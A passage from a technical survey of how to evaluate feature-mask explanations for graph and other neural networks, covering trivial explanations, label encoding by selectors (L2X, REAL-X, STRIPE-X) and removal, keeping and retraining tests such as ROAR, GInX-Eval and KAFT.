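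This suggests that GSAT's output is less closely tied to its mask than the scores imply. However, the measure is cruder than the property Chen and colleagues define. Their definition requires the prediction to change when the true label probabilities change, but the random scores may alter only edges irrelevant to the label. A predictor whose output changes too much in response to such edges would also do well on this measure.

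Chen and colleagues' own method, GMT, first trains a selector and classifier with sampled subgraphs, then keeps the selector and trains a new classifier that works without sampling. They report improvements of up to 10 percent in both interpretability and generalization across 12 benchmarks. But the gates were learned with the original classifier, so the new one may rely on the selected edges differently.

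Anyone reading a mask should therefore find out how the model makes its final prediction. If the model runs once on weighted edges, the reader can estimate the gap for that molecule by averaging the outputs over a hundred sampled masks and comparing that average with the output of the single run.

### The smallest sufficient part and all the causes

Azzolin and colleagues show that a mask can be misleading even if training goes perfectly. They consider a model that always predicts correctly and whose gates are either fully open or at rest. Each open gate then adds the same amount, log(1/r), to the KL penalty. The loss is therefore lowest when the mask contains the smallest subgraph from which the model can predict the right label. Azzolin and colleagues call this a trivial explanation and prove the same result for GISST's sparsity penalty.

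To show that such an explanation can be unfaithful, Azzolin and colleagues use a simple task in which the label is "yes" if a graph contains at least one edge. In a triangle, any one of the three edges is enough for a "yes", so the trivial explanation is a single edge. That edge is fully sufficient, because the answer stays "yes" whatever happens to the other two. But it isn't necessary at all, because removing it leaves two edges and the same answer. Azzolin and colleagues define the degree of faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either one is zero, so this explanation scores zero.

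To get a necessity score above zero in this task, an explanation must include every edge in the graph. For a graph with a thousand edges, highlighting all of them is faithful but not very helpful. The smallest explanation, a single edge, is easier to read but leaves out 999 others that could have produced the same answer.

This problem occurs even when the data are unambiguous, unlike the one with −OH and methyl. In the edge task we know the rule exactly, but the gap remains because the mask shows one sufficient cause, while faithfulness as defined here concerns all of them. The same thing happens in a molecule with three −OH groups, any one of which would make it soluble.

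Trivial explanations can also fail to distinguish one model from another. For example, one model may use the rule "the graph has an edge" and another the rule "every node has an edge". When a graph satisfies both rules, any single edge in it is a trivial explanation for both, since an edge and its two end nodes satisfy either rule. Collecting explanations from many such graphs doesn't help, because the trivial explanations are the same for both rules.

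Explanations of "no" answers can be even stranger. Suppose two nodes are joined and a third stands alone, so the second rule gives "no". All three nodes are equally good trivial explanations, because any one of them, extracted from the graph on its own, is a node without an edge. A user would expect the explanation to be the isolated third node.

Azzolin and colleagues compare these with prime implicants. A prime implicant is a minimal part of the graph that guarantees the prediction no matter how much of the rest is added back. On the triangle, one edge is a prime implicant for the first rule. The second rule needs two edges, because with only one, the third node could be added back without an edge. Prime implicants can therefore distinguish the two rules, but finding them is generally impractical for large graphs.

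However, if a graph gets a "yes" because it contains a certain pattern, every trivial explanation is also a prime implicant. Under the rule "soluble if there is an −OH", for example, a mask on one −OH guarantees the prediction for a soluble molecule. Azzolin and colleagues prove this only for positive cases, so it doesn't cover a molecule that is insoluble because it has no −OH. Even for a soluble molecule, the −OH in the explanation isn't necessary for the prediction if the molecule has a second one.

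Some gates are usually neither fully open nor at rest, which can be useful. In the calculation for duplicated features, three interchangeable −OH groups with L/β = 5 would each score about 0.65. Scores like these, well below 1 but clearly above r = 0.5, would suggest that the prediction has several possible causes. A user who kept only the top-ranked group would miss this.

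## Checking whether the choice of features gives away the label

Under the rule "soluble if there is an −OH", a mask on one −OH group at least identifies a reason for the prediction. But training the selector and predictor jointly can also produce an accurate model whose masks identify no reason. The selector processes the whole molecule before it sets the gates, so it can predict the label and encode it in its choice of gates for the predictor to use.

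Suppose every molecule in the data contains carbon and hydrogen. A selector could keep a single carbon atom when an −OH group is present and a single hydrogen atom when it is absent. The predictor then only has to learn that carbon means "soluble" and hydrogen means "insoluble". The model is right every time with a one-atom mask, and a reader would wrongly conclude that carbon makes molecules dissolve. Encoding is this predictive power that comes from which features the selector kept, beyond what their values provide.

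A choice of one feature out of ten has ten possible outcomes, so it can carry up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. That is enough to identify one of ten classes, and encoding solubility takes only one bit. If the selector can keep any number of the ten features, it can produce 1,024 patterns, and the limit rises to 10 bits.

### One feature can be enough

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that joint training can favor this behavior. Their first lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty grows with the number of features kept. Under these conditions, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. In the proof, the selector classifies the input and keeps a different feature to stand for each class. Keeping no features can also stand for a class, which is why the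 bound is "at most one" rather than "exactly one".

The result extends to labels that the input doesn't fully determine. The selector's choice of features then encodes a probability instead of a class. With ten features, the 1,024 possible selections could represent evenly spaced probabilities between 0 and 1, and the predictor could recover the right probability to within 0.0005 without using any feature's value.

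Jethani and colleagues let L2X's selector keep only one of the 784 pixels in each image of a handwritten digit. The model still classified 96.0 percent of the images correctly, compared with 97.8 percent for a network given the full image. A black-or-white pixel has only two possible values, so its value alone could identify at most two of the ten digits, or about a fifth of the images. Most of the accuracy must therefore come from which pixel the selector chose.

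To detect encoding in general, Jethani and colleagues use a method called EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on random masks that keep each pixel with probability 0.5, regardless of the image. These masks are unrelated to the label, so the predictor can learn only from the pixels' values. EVAL-X then measures the predictor's accuracy on the masks under test. With L2X's single pixels, its accuracy was 11.4 percent, close to chance. INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1 to 50.3 percent.

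A low EVAL-X score can also occur because the predictor has hardly trained on masks as small as the one being tested. Random masks on 784 pixels keep about 392 of them, with a standard deviation of 14, so the EVAL-X predictor almost never trains on a mask with one pixel or even a hundred. This doesn't matter for L2X, because no predictor could recognize ten digits from the value of one pixel. It may matter for INVASE, which kept much the same pixels for every digit, so its choice of pixels could encode less about the label. Jethani and colleagues got similar results from EVAL-X and from models trained separately on each subset of features, but that comparison is feasible only when there are few features.

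The problem also appeared when Jethani and colleagues trained the same methods on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy was 75.0 percent with its own predictor but 54.0 percent under EVAL-X, little better than chance.

### Leaving out the feature that decides which others matter

A mask can include relevant features and still omit an important one. Suppose again that the −OH group determines solubility in small molecules and a charged group determines it in large ones. The selector can use the molecule's size to keep only the group that matters. The predictor can then infer which rule applies from which group was kept, so it doesn't need the size. The mask therefore omits size for every molecule, even though size determines which group matters.

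Jethani and colleagues call such a feature a control flow feature; "switch" is a shorter name. Their second lemma covers labels produced by a decision tree in which each branch ends in a rule that uses a distinct set of features. If the penalty grows with the number of features kept, the best solution leaves out any feature that only chooses between branches.

They give a medical example using troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, images of the heart may be the best guide to the risk of death, but if troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A mask that shows only the X-ray hides the troponin result that made the X-ray relevant.

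### Masks on nodes that never vary

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* that a mask on a graph can completely miss the reason for a prediction. In their synthetic dataset, each graph contains red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green node and one violet node with no connections. The label is "yes" if there are more blue nodes than red. The green and violet nodes are the same in every graph, so they carry no information about the label.

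A selector could count the red and blue nodes, then keep the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The predictor outputs "yes" for violet and "no" for green. For a graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, the selector keeps violet and the predictor correctly outputs "yes". The model is always right because the selector counted the red and blue nodes, but the mask shows neither color. Another model could swap the roles of green and violet and be just as accurate, so the same mask can accompany opposite outputs.

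Azzolin and colleagues prove that this kind of solution can be optimal. Their theorem assumes that the graph fully determines the label and that every graph contains a set of fixed nodes, one for each class. It also assumes that every gate is either fully open or at its resting value, with at least one fully open. A selector that opens only the fixed node for the correct class then minimizes the training objective, averaged over the true data distribution. The theorem covers GSAT, LRI, CAL, SMGNN and a version of GMT.

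For GSAT, the prediction error is zero, so only the penalty of log(1/r) for the single open gate remains. Since at least one gate has to be open, no mask can have a lower loss. Keeping all eight red and blue nodes in the example would make the penalty eight times as large. A second theorem extends this to groups of nodes that need not appear in every graph. A mask on an uninformative group never has a higher loss than a mask on the real pattern, as long as the group is no larger than the pattern. In the solubility data, a carbon atom is smaller than an −OH group, so the penalty is lower for the carbon.

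The proof uses the on/off penalty for both GSAT and LRI, so it covers LRI-Bernoulli but not LRI-Gaussian, which has a different penalty. Azzolin and colleagues also did not run experiments with LRI.

### What happens to the noise at r

The proof also leaves out the noise that remains on a gate with probability r. Its predictor compares the gate probabilities, which are 1 for the node that signals the label and r for the other, so the comparison never fails. Using probabilities matches how GSAT predicts after training, when it weights the input by keep probabilities, but during training the predictor receives random draws.

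If those draws were all-or-nothing and r were 0.7, the violet gate would be open in 70 percent of draws even when green was the signal. In those draws, both nodes would get through and the predictor would have to guess, so its overall accuracy would be 65 percent. GSAT's softened gates preserve more of the signal, because a gate with a keep probability of exactly 1 always has the value 1, while a gate at 0.7 always has a value below 1. If the open gate had a more realistic keep probability of 0.99, it would have the higher value in 93 percent of draws at GSAT's temperature of 1.

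The selector could also repeat the signal. If every graph had ten green and ten violet nodes, all ten resting gates would be open in 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, of all-or-nothing draws. But opening ten gates incurs ten times the penalty of opening one, so the noise raises the penalty for encoding without preventing it.

Resting gates also let the predictor count the colors itself. When the model weights each node by its keep probability and every gate rests at 0.3, five blue nodes count as 1.5 and three red ones as 0.9, so blue still has the higher count. The model could therefore be accurate with a flat mask and no penalty. The theorem excludes this case by requiring one open gate, but it could occur in practice.

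### What ordinary training produces

A theorem about the best possible solution doesn't show that training will find it. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of model with their normal objectives, choosing settings that favored small masks. GSAT uses random gates. SMGNN penalizes the size and uncertainty of its scores but has no random draws, and DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes. The researchers used the colored graphs, digit images converted to graphs, and tweets labelled by sentiment. They added one comma and one full stop to every tweet as separate nodes, so that neither could indicate the sentiment.

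| Data | Model | Test accuracy | What the example masks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored graphs | GSAT | 100.0% | About one red node for "no", one blue node for "yes" |
| Colored graphs | DIR, top 1% | 98.0% | The violet node for "no", about one blue node for "yes" |
| Colored graphs | SMGNN | 98.9% | The green and violet nodes for "no", nothing for "yes" |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit and some background |
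| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background |
| Tweets | GSAT | 84.0% | Every word |
| Tweets | DIR, top 10% | 82.5% | Punctuation for one class, often words like "the" for the other |
| Tweets | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words |

These results show that uninformative masks can arise unintentionally. However, the descriptions come from individual training runs, and DIR kept far fewer nodes than it usually does (1 percent instead of 50 on the colored graphs). The clearest cases also come from the two methods without random gates. SMGNN's masks on tweets were sensible, so even a method prone to this failure doesn't always produce it.

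GSAT's masks on the colored graphs look better than a mask on green or violet, but they have a similar problem. Most graphs contain both colors, so one red node is almost no evidence of which color has more nodes. The selector's choice of a red node over a blue one, however, reveals the answer. The mask doesn't show whether the predictor used that choice or counted the nodes whose gates were at rest.

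On Mutag, GSAT's masks tended to mark carbon and nitrogen atoms, which on their own are poor predictors of whether a molecule causes mutations. Nobody knows the full rule for that label, so this is only weak evidence of encoding. Azzolin and colleagues also show that a developer can deliberately train a model to give uninformative masks while losing little accuracy.

### A definition based on conditional dependence

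Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn these examples into a general definition. Let v be a set of features, let x_v be their values, and let E_v be 1 when the selector keeps exactly that set and 0 otherwise. A mask encodes if the label y still depends on E_v once the values x_v are known, for masks that occur with more than zero probability. In that case

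P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a),

where a stands for the values of the kept features. The left side uses the values and the fact that the selector chose them. The right side uses only the values.

Every molecule in the solubility data contains carbon, and half of them dissolve, so a molecule with carbon has a 0.5 probability of dissolving. If the selector keeps a carbon only when the molecule dissolves, knowing that the selector chose it raises this probability to 1, so the mask encodes the label. An −OH group already makes the probability 1, so knowing that the selector chose it doesn't change the probability.

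Encoding can also use words that seem relevant. Puli and colleagues consider movie reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector could use "not great" to predict that the review is negative, then keep only "terrible" because it is a stronger negative word. The kept word supports the right prediction, but it describes the day. Someone who saw only "terrible" wouldn't know whether it referred to the movie, and the selector's choice supplies that information.

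If a mask doesn't encode, the two probabilities are equal, so all the information the mask gives about the label is in the values it shows. Puli and colleagues also show that such a mask includes every predictive input the selector used to build it. For instance, the selector can't base its choice on troponin and then hide troponin when troponin carries further information about the label.

This guarantee doesn't make a mask useful or faithful. A mask that always keeps the carbon ring doesn't encode the label, because its choice never varies, but the ring carries no information about solubility. Where −OH and methyl always occur together, a mask that keeps only the methyl doesn't encode the label either, but it is unfaithful if the model used only the −OH.

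The definition also counts some selectors that seem sensible as encoding. Suppose a table has a column that is 1 for molecules with an −OH group and 0 for the rest, and a selector keeps this column when it is 1 and keeps nothing otherwise. An empty mask then reveals that the molecule is insoluble, so the selector encodes. To avoid encoding, it has to keep the column for insoluble molecules as well.

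### Which scores can detect encoding

Many evaluation scores favor predictive masks, so they may also favor masks that encode. Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector if it never gives its best possible value to a mask that encodes, and a strong detector if it ranks every mask that doesn't encode above every mask that does.

One test of existing scores uses three coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. When c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. When c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The mask under test keeps a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, so it always hides c. The value of a alone predicts the label with 70 percent accuracy. Knowing that the mask kept a reveals that c = 1 and raises the accuracy to 90 percent, so the mask encodes, meaning that the choice of feature gives information about the label beyond the feature's value.

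ROAR and FRESH, in the form that Puli and colleagues analyze, check whether the features left out of the mask can still predict the label. A mask gets the best score when those features do no better than guessing. Here the mask includes a whenever a matters and b whenever b matters, so the remaining features are useless for prediction. The mask therefore gets the best score on both tests, which means neither is even a weak detector.

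EVAL-X does better because it asks how well the values alone predict the label. In its exact form, the score is the average of log P(y | x_v = a). Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. The coin-flip data show why, using natural logarithms:

| Mask | Encodes? | EVAL-X score | Dependence between choice and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, with a when c = 1 or b when c = 0 | No | −0.33 | 0 |
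| a when c = 1, b when c = 0 | Yes | −0.44 | 0.10 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | 0 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | 0 |

The mask with the best score includes the switch and doesn't encode, but it requires two features. If users want only one feature, the encoding mask gets the highest EVAL-X score, ahead of both constant masks. Such limits are common because people ask for short explanations.

Puli and colleagues propose a score, STRIPE-X, that combines EVAL-X with a direct measure of encoding. The measure is the mutual information between E_v and the label given the values x_v, averaged over the masks that the selector produces. It is zero exactly when the mask doesn't encode, and it appears in the last column above. Subtracting 2.5 times this measure from the EVAL-X score lowers the encoding mask's score to −0.70, just below those of the two constant masks. Puli and colleagues prove that STRIPE-X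 is a strong detector, and they used it to find encoding in explanations that large language models gave for the sentiment of movie reviews.

A drawback of strong detection is that it requires "always c" to rank above the encoding mask, even though c alone predicts the label no better than a coin toss and the encoding mask shows the feature that the label follows. The penalty also has to be large enough for the data, since a mask that encodes for only a few inputs has a small average dependence. In practice, nobody knows the exact probabilities, so users have to estimate both parts of the score with trained models.

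### Training the predictor on random masks

A model can't use a code that its predictor has never learned. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced alongside EVAL-X, therefore trains the predictor on random masks that keep each feature with probability 0.5. The selector learns to choose a small set of features that lets this predictor do well. The predictor can train before the selector or alongside it, with similar results, as long as it never trains on the selector's masks. In the solubility data, the predictor would learn that carbon occurs equally often in both classes, so the selector would gain nothing by keeping a carbon.

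This makes the predictor's task harder because it must handle every possible subset of features, instead of the few a selector tends to choose. On the digit images, REAL-X was right 93.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.0 percent for L2X. Under EVAL-X its accuracy fell only to 86.7 percent, but this comparison favors REAL-X because EVAL-X trains its predictor in the same way. The chest X-rays offer a more independent check. Two radiologists ranked the masks from four methods on 50 images, judging whether each showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. These rankings are evidence that the masks are plausible, but the radiologists did not judge whether they reflect the model.

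REAL-X can still leave a switch out of its explanation if the penalty is too strong. Suppose its predictor has learned the exact probabilities for the three coin flips, and the penalty is λ per kept feature. The mask with the switch scores −0.33 − 2λ, the mask without it scores −0.44 − λ, and an empty mask scores −0.69. The mask with the switch is best when λ is below 0.12, the mask without it is best between 0.12 and 0.25, and the empty mask is best above 0.25. Training on random masks prevents the predictor from learning to read the label from the choice of features, but the selector can still use a feature without penalty if it leaves that feature out of the mask.

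Azzolin and colleagues raise a further problem with graphs. If random masking removes three of the five blue nodes in the earlier example, red nodes outnumber the remaining blue ones, but the training label is still "yes". The predictor can learn only how likely each label is given the remaining nodes, which may leave the label far less certain than it is for the full graph.

### Replacing hidden features with random draws

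Hide&Seek keeps joint training but hides the pattern of gates by filling each blocked position with an independent random draw. If the features are independent of one another, the predictor can't distinguish these values from real ones, so the choice of gates can't pass information to it.

Correlated features weaken this protection. Suppose two columns are always equal and neither is related to solubility. The selector could keep both for soluble molecules and replace one for insoluble molecules. If each column is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the replacement will differ from the other column in half of the draws. A predictor that outputs "insoluble" when the columns differ and "soluble" otherwise would be right 75 percent of the time. Drawing replacements conditional on the kept features would prevent this, but such draws are hard to produce.

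### Tests with a known switch

Researchers compare these methods on a family of synthetic tests called Syn1 to Syn6. Each row has 11 independent features drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + f). In Jethani and colleagues' version, f follows one of three rules:

- **Rule A:** f = exp(x₁x₂)
- **Rule B:** f = exp(x₃² + x₄² + x₅² + x₆² − 4)
- **Rule C:** f = exp(−10 sin(0.2x₇) + |x₈| + x₉ + e^(−x₁₀) − 2.4)

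Syn1, Syn2 and Syn3 apply rules A, B and C, respectively, to every row. In the other three tests, the sign of x₁₁ determines which of two rules applies. Syn4 uses rule A when x₁₁ is negative and rule B otherwise, Syn5 uses A and C, and Syn6 uses B and C. A complete mask for these tests should always include x₁₁.

Jethani and colleagues measured how often the choice of features gave away the label. They also built a control method, BASE-X, which trains its gates the same way as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

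| Method | Switch found on Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| INVASE | 41% | 47% | 38% |
| L2X | 24% | 31% | 62% |
| BASE-X | 35% | 25% | 27% |

REAL-X and BASE-X are alike except for joint training, so the gap between them suggests that joint training is the cause. Under the second lemma, perfectly trained joint methods would never keep the switch. Jethani and colleagues attribute the higher rates to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X being allowed to select more features than it needs.

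Choosing by predictive performance would have led users to the wrong method. On Syn4, REAL-X found the switch, but its predictions had an AUC of 0.782, against 0.803 for INVASE. Its masks were also longer because it kept more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7 percent of its selections, compared with 1.3 percent for INVASE.

Ellinson and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own runs on Syn4 to Syn6. The median rate of selecting the switch feature, x₁₁, was 100 percent for both REAL-X and Hide&Seek, compared with about 51 percent for INVASE and 58 percent for L2X. These tests suit Hide&Seek because their features are independent, so simple random draws are realistic. The results were weaker on credit data with correlated columns. A selector could also score 100 percent on the switch by always keeping x₁₁, regardless of the input, because the switch matters for every row.

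### The same failure in text rationales

Joint training for text can have the same problem. In Lei and colleagues' design, the selector reads a whole beer review, so it could signal a high rating by keeping only a comma and a low one by keeping only a full stop. Yu and colleagues described this failure in 2019 and proposed adding a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out. The selector learns to leave out only words that don't help this network. Keeping only a comma then fails, because the rest of the review still reveals the rating. Azzolin and colleagues review this remedy and several later ones.

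The remedy pushes the selector to keep every word correlated with the label, including redundant and misleading ones, so the rationales grow longer. It also misses the same kind of failure as ROAR. In the coin-flip data, the mask that hides the switch leaves nothing useful behind, so the third network wouldn't detect the problem. According to Azzolin and colleagues, DIR has a similar safeguard, but it still marked punctuation in the tweets.

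Other researchers have changed how the networks share information. Chang and colleagues (2019) train three competing networks for each class, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, and the networks are hard to keep in balance. Liu and colleagues (2022) let the selector and predictor share one encoder, the part of a network that turns words into internal representations. Azzolin and colleagues think sharing an encoder helps but is not enough, because GSAT also shares one and its masks still left out much of what the prediction depends on.

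Joint training can also fail without encoding. Yu and colleagues (2021) study a failure called interlocking, in which the predictor adapts too closely to poor selections early in training. If the selector at first keeps mostly rings, the predictor learns to predict from rings. Switching to the −OH group then brings no immediate benefit, because the predictor hasn't learned to use it, so the selector keeps choosing rings. Interlocking usually shows up as poor accuracy because the model relies on poor features, but accuracy doesn't reveal encoding, since a model that encodes can have perfect accuracy.

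Liu and colleagues (2025) add an opponent that can select any words in the text to make the predictor give a randomly chosen answer. The predictor learns to be as uncertain as possible about that selection. If the predictor had learned to treat a comma as a sign of a high rating, the opponent could select a comma from a bad review, and the predictor would learn to stop relying on commas. Azzolin and colleagues note that the method assumes the true evidence for a class appears more often in examples of that class. That is reasonable for a word like "delicious", but it can fail on the colored graphs, where a graph labelled "no" can contain any number of blue nodes as long as it has at least as many red ones.

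## Testing by removing, keeping and swapping features

Even a mask that doesn't reveal the label can misidentify the features the model uses, so testers also change the input and run the model again. They keep only the marked features, delete them, or replace the unmarked features with parts of another input.

### Scores for keeping and deleting

DeYoung and colleagues use two scores for text, both of which measure a drop in the probability of the predicted label. The sufficiency score is the drop when the model receives only the explanation, and it should be low. The necessity score is the drop when the model receives the text without the explanation, and it should be high.

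Researchers who work on graphs often count correct predictions instead. Let f(G) be the class that the model predicts for a graph G, y the true label and E the explanation. Christiansen and colleagues use

Fid− = average of | 1[f(G) = y] − 1[f(E) = y] |

Fid+ = average of | 1[f(G) = y] − 1[f(G without E) = y] |,

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Fid− ("fidelity minus") measures sufficiency, so low values are good. Fid+ measures necessity, so high values are good. Because of the absolute value, a prediction that goes from wrong to right counts as much as one that goes from right to wrong. A model that moves from one wrong class to another adds nothing to either score. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, also list versions that use the probability of the true label and so register smaller changes.

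An example with invented numbers shows how to read the scores. A molecule has ten groups of atoms, and a mask marks two of them. The model gives 0.95 for "soluble" on the whole molecule, 0.90 on the two marked groups alone and 0.70 on the other eight. The sufficiency score is 0.05 and the necessity score is 0.25. (Fid− and Fid+ are both zero for this molecule, because the model answers "soluble" all three times.) To judge the scores, a tester draws many random pairs of groups from the same molecule and scores them the same way. Here are two possible outcomes:

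| What the tester keeps or deletes | Kept alone | Sufficiency score | Deleted | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two marked groups | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Random pairs, first outcome | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Random pairs, second outcome | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

In the first outcome, the model predicts "soluble" for almost any fragment, so the mask is hardly better than chance. In the second, the same two scores are strong evidence for the mask.

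The random masks need to be the same size as the mask under test, because a mask with nine of the ten groups would get a good sufficiency score almost regardless of which nine it marked. For this reason, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compares only explanations with the same share of edges. In text, one method's top result may be a single word and another's may be a pair of phrases, so Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, match the number of words across methods and add a random baseline of the same average size. They also average the number of changed predictions over many explanation lengths to avoid choosing a cutoff.

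Without such a reference, the scores can mislead. Christiansen and colleagues tested ProtGNN, which classifies a graph by comparing it with examples learned in training, on a small set of molecules called MUTAG. They measured how far the label probabilities moved when the model received only the explanation. The explanations got a seemingly perfect score of 0.00, but so did random pieces of the same size. Another model of this type, PIGNN+P, did much worse than chance on Ba2Motif. Deleting its explanations changed whether the prediction was correct for 1 percent of graphs, compared with 50 percent when random pieces were deleted.

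### When the deletion itself does the damage

A drop in accuracy after features are removed may be due to lost information or to distribution shift. Amara and colleagues separated these causes on a synthetic dataset called BA-HouseGrid, where each graph has a random base with either houses or grids attached, and the attached shape determines the label. They deliberately deleted edges from the base first. These edges don't affect the label, yet accuracy fell. When they fine-tuned the model on the reduced graphs before testing it, accuracy did not fall. The first drop therefore came from distribution shift.

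The same problem can affect sufficiency tests. Amara and colleagues studied a model trained on molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. In the model's internal representations, fragments known to be toxic lay closer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones, and the model classified these fragments as non-toxic. An explanation that correctly identified such a fragment would therefore get a low sufficiency score.

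Some of Amara and colleagues' evidence is less clear. On a set of digit images converted to graphs, a mask that marked every edge except the expected ones got the best faithfulness score. They attribute such results to distribution shift. But the expected edges made up only about a quarter of each graph, so the reversed mask kept roughly three times as many edges, and its size alone may explain its score.

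Deletion can also be incomplete. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* points out that an earlier evaluation of the SubgraphX method set the features of the marked nodes to zero but left their edges in place, so other nodes could still pass messages through them. Amara and colleagues compared deleting edges with setting their weights to zero. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell by tenths when they deleted the edges but only by hundredths when they set the weights to zero. They conclude that a model can still learn from edges with zero weight, so they prefer deletion, although it produces less realistic graphs.

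A comparison with random masks doesn't solve the problem of distribution shift. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, found that most explanation methods scored better on fidelity than random edge scores, and cited this as a sign that the fidelity scores are correct. But one mask can produce a more unusual graph than another mask of the same size. Deleting a whole ring may leave a plausible molecule, while deleting the same number of scattered atoms leaves disconnected fragments.

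### Retraining on what is left

Hooker and colleagues (2019) respond to this objection by retraining the model. Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Score the features of every training and test input with the explanation method.
2. Delete the highest-scoring share of features, say 30 percent, from every input.
3. Train a fresh model on the reduced training data and measure its accuracy on the reduced test data.
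4. Compare that accuracy with the result of deleting a random 30 percent.

If the explanation method finds important features, deleting them and retraining the model should reduce accuracy more than deleting random features and retraining. The new model is trained on the reduced inputs, so they are no longer outside its training distribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for this distribution shift, but notes that every point on the curve requires a full training run, which has limited ROAR to small-scale use.

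ROAR measures whether a model can still learn the label from the remaining features, rather than which features the original model used. Suppose the original solubility model uses only the −OH, and a faithful mask marks it. Once ROAR deletes the −OH from all molecules, the retrained model learns to use the methyl and is just as accurate. ROAR would then rate the faithful mask as useless.

GInX-Eval brings this approach to graphs. Amara and colleagues delete the highest-ranked fraction t of edges, fine-tune the trained model on the reduced graphs and compute

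GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after deleting the fraction t.

A higher score means the deleted edges were harder to replace. A second score, EdgeRank, tests the order of the edges by giving early losses more weight. A loss of 0.3 in accuracy from the first tenth of the edges adds 0.3 to EdgeRank, while the same loss from the ninth tenth adds 0.06.

On BA-HouseGrid, accuracy fell sharply after 10 percent of the edges were deleted in the correct order, but only after 20 percent were deleted in random order. On most of the other datasets, though, deleting random edges hurt accuracy about as much as deleting the expected ones. Amara and colleagues suggest that a random selection contains a few of the informative edges, and that losing even a few hurts because those edges depend on one another. They also report that MUTAG models remained about 85 percent accurate after a random half of the edges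 was deleted, which suggests a lot of redundancy. GSAT scored close to both the random masks and the expected edges. We can't judge from this whether GSAT's masks were good, because the test barely separated good masks from random ones.

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of the original model, so GInX-Eval stays somewhat closer to that model than ROAR does. But the model can still learn to use the methyl during fine-tuning, once the −OH is gone. Amara and colleagues note that when edges are correlated, accuracy may stay level for a while and then collapse when the last of them is removed.

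### Keeping features instead of removing them

ROAR rated several widely used explanation methods as no better than random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace this surprising result to the unrealistic assumption that nothing useful for the task remains after the highest-scoring features are removed. The original model may have overlooked some useful features or ignored redundant ones, and a retrained model can learn from both.

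Cai and colleagues call one source of leftover information the sign issue. Many attribution methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring features first, so the negatively scored ones remain, even though they may be very informative. Cai and colleagues prove that under certain conditions these features carry more information about the label after the deletion than before.

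A feature that supports a class can still get a negative score. Suppose a classifier starts with equal probabilities of 0.33 for three classes, and a feature then adds 1 to class A's raw score, 2 to class B's and 0 to class C's. Raising e to the power of each score gives 2.7, 7.4 and 1, so the probability of A falls to 2.7 / 11.1 = 0.24. The feature lowers A's probability even though it raises A's raw score, because it raises B's raw score more.

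Cai and colleagues instead keep the highest-scoring features, delete the rest and then retrain or fine-tune the model. In KEAR ("keep and retrain") they train a new model from scratch. In KAFT ("keep and fine-tune") they adjust the original model using 20 percent of the training data. In KAFT-C they adjust only its final classification layer. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the test still depends on what the original model learned to detect. KAFT-C uses a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training passes, which makes it about 100 times faster than KEAR. A companion test, |RAFT-C|, deletes the features with the largest absolute scores and again adjusts only the final layer.

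They first compared three gradient-based methods on three image datasets, deleting 90 percent of the pixels. Under ROAR all three did worse than random, and their order changed from one dataset to the next. Under the new tests, integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, came first every time. They then measured the area between the accuracy curves of KAFT-C and |RAFT-C|, which is large when an explanation separates useful pixels from useless ones:

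| Data and model | Plain gradients | Smoothed gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |

Cai and colleagues take the stable order as support for their tests, since theory also favors integrated gradients. This is partly circular, because the tests are meant to check such expectations. A later result is more convincing because it went against the theory. On the larger ImageNet dataset, integrated gradients scored 21.5 with a ResNet50 model but only 3.3 with SwinT, a transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects along the path may cancel. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps both inputs equal, so every gradient on it is zero and both inputs get zero attribution. When they added noise to the points on the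 path, the score on SwinT rose to 30.1.

None of these experiments used learned gates. Keep probabilities are never negative, so the sign issue doesn't arise in this form, but the problem of leftover information from redundant features does. Keeping features can also give a wrong mask a high score. If the model used only the −OH and the mask marks only the methyl, the new model that KEAR trains on methyl groups is still perfectly accurate. KAFT-C does better if the frozen layers never learned to detect a methyl, because the new final layer then has no methyl signal to use.

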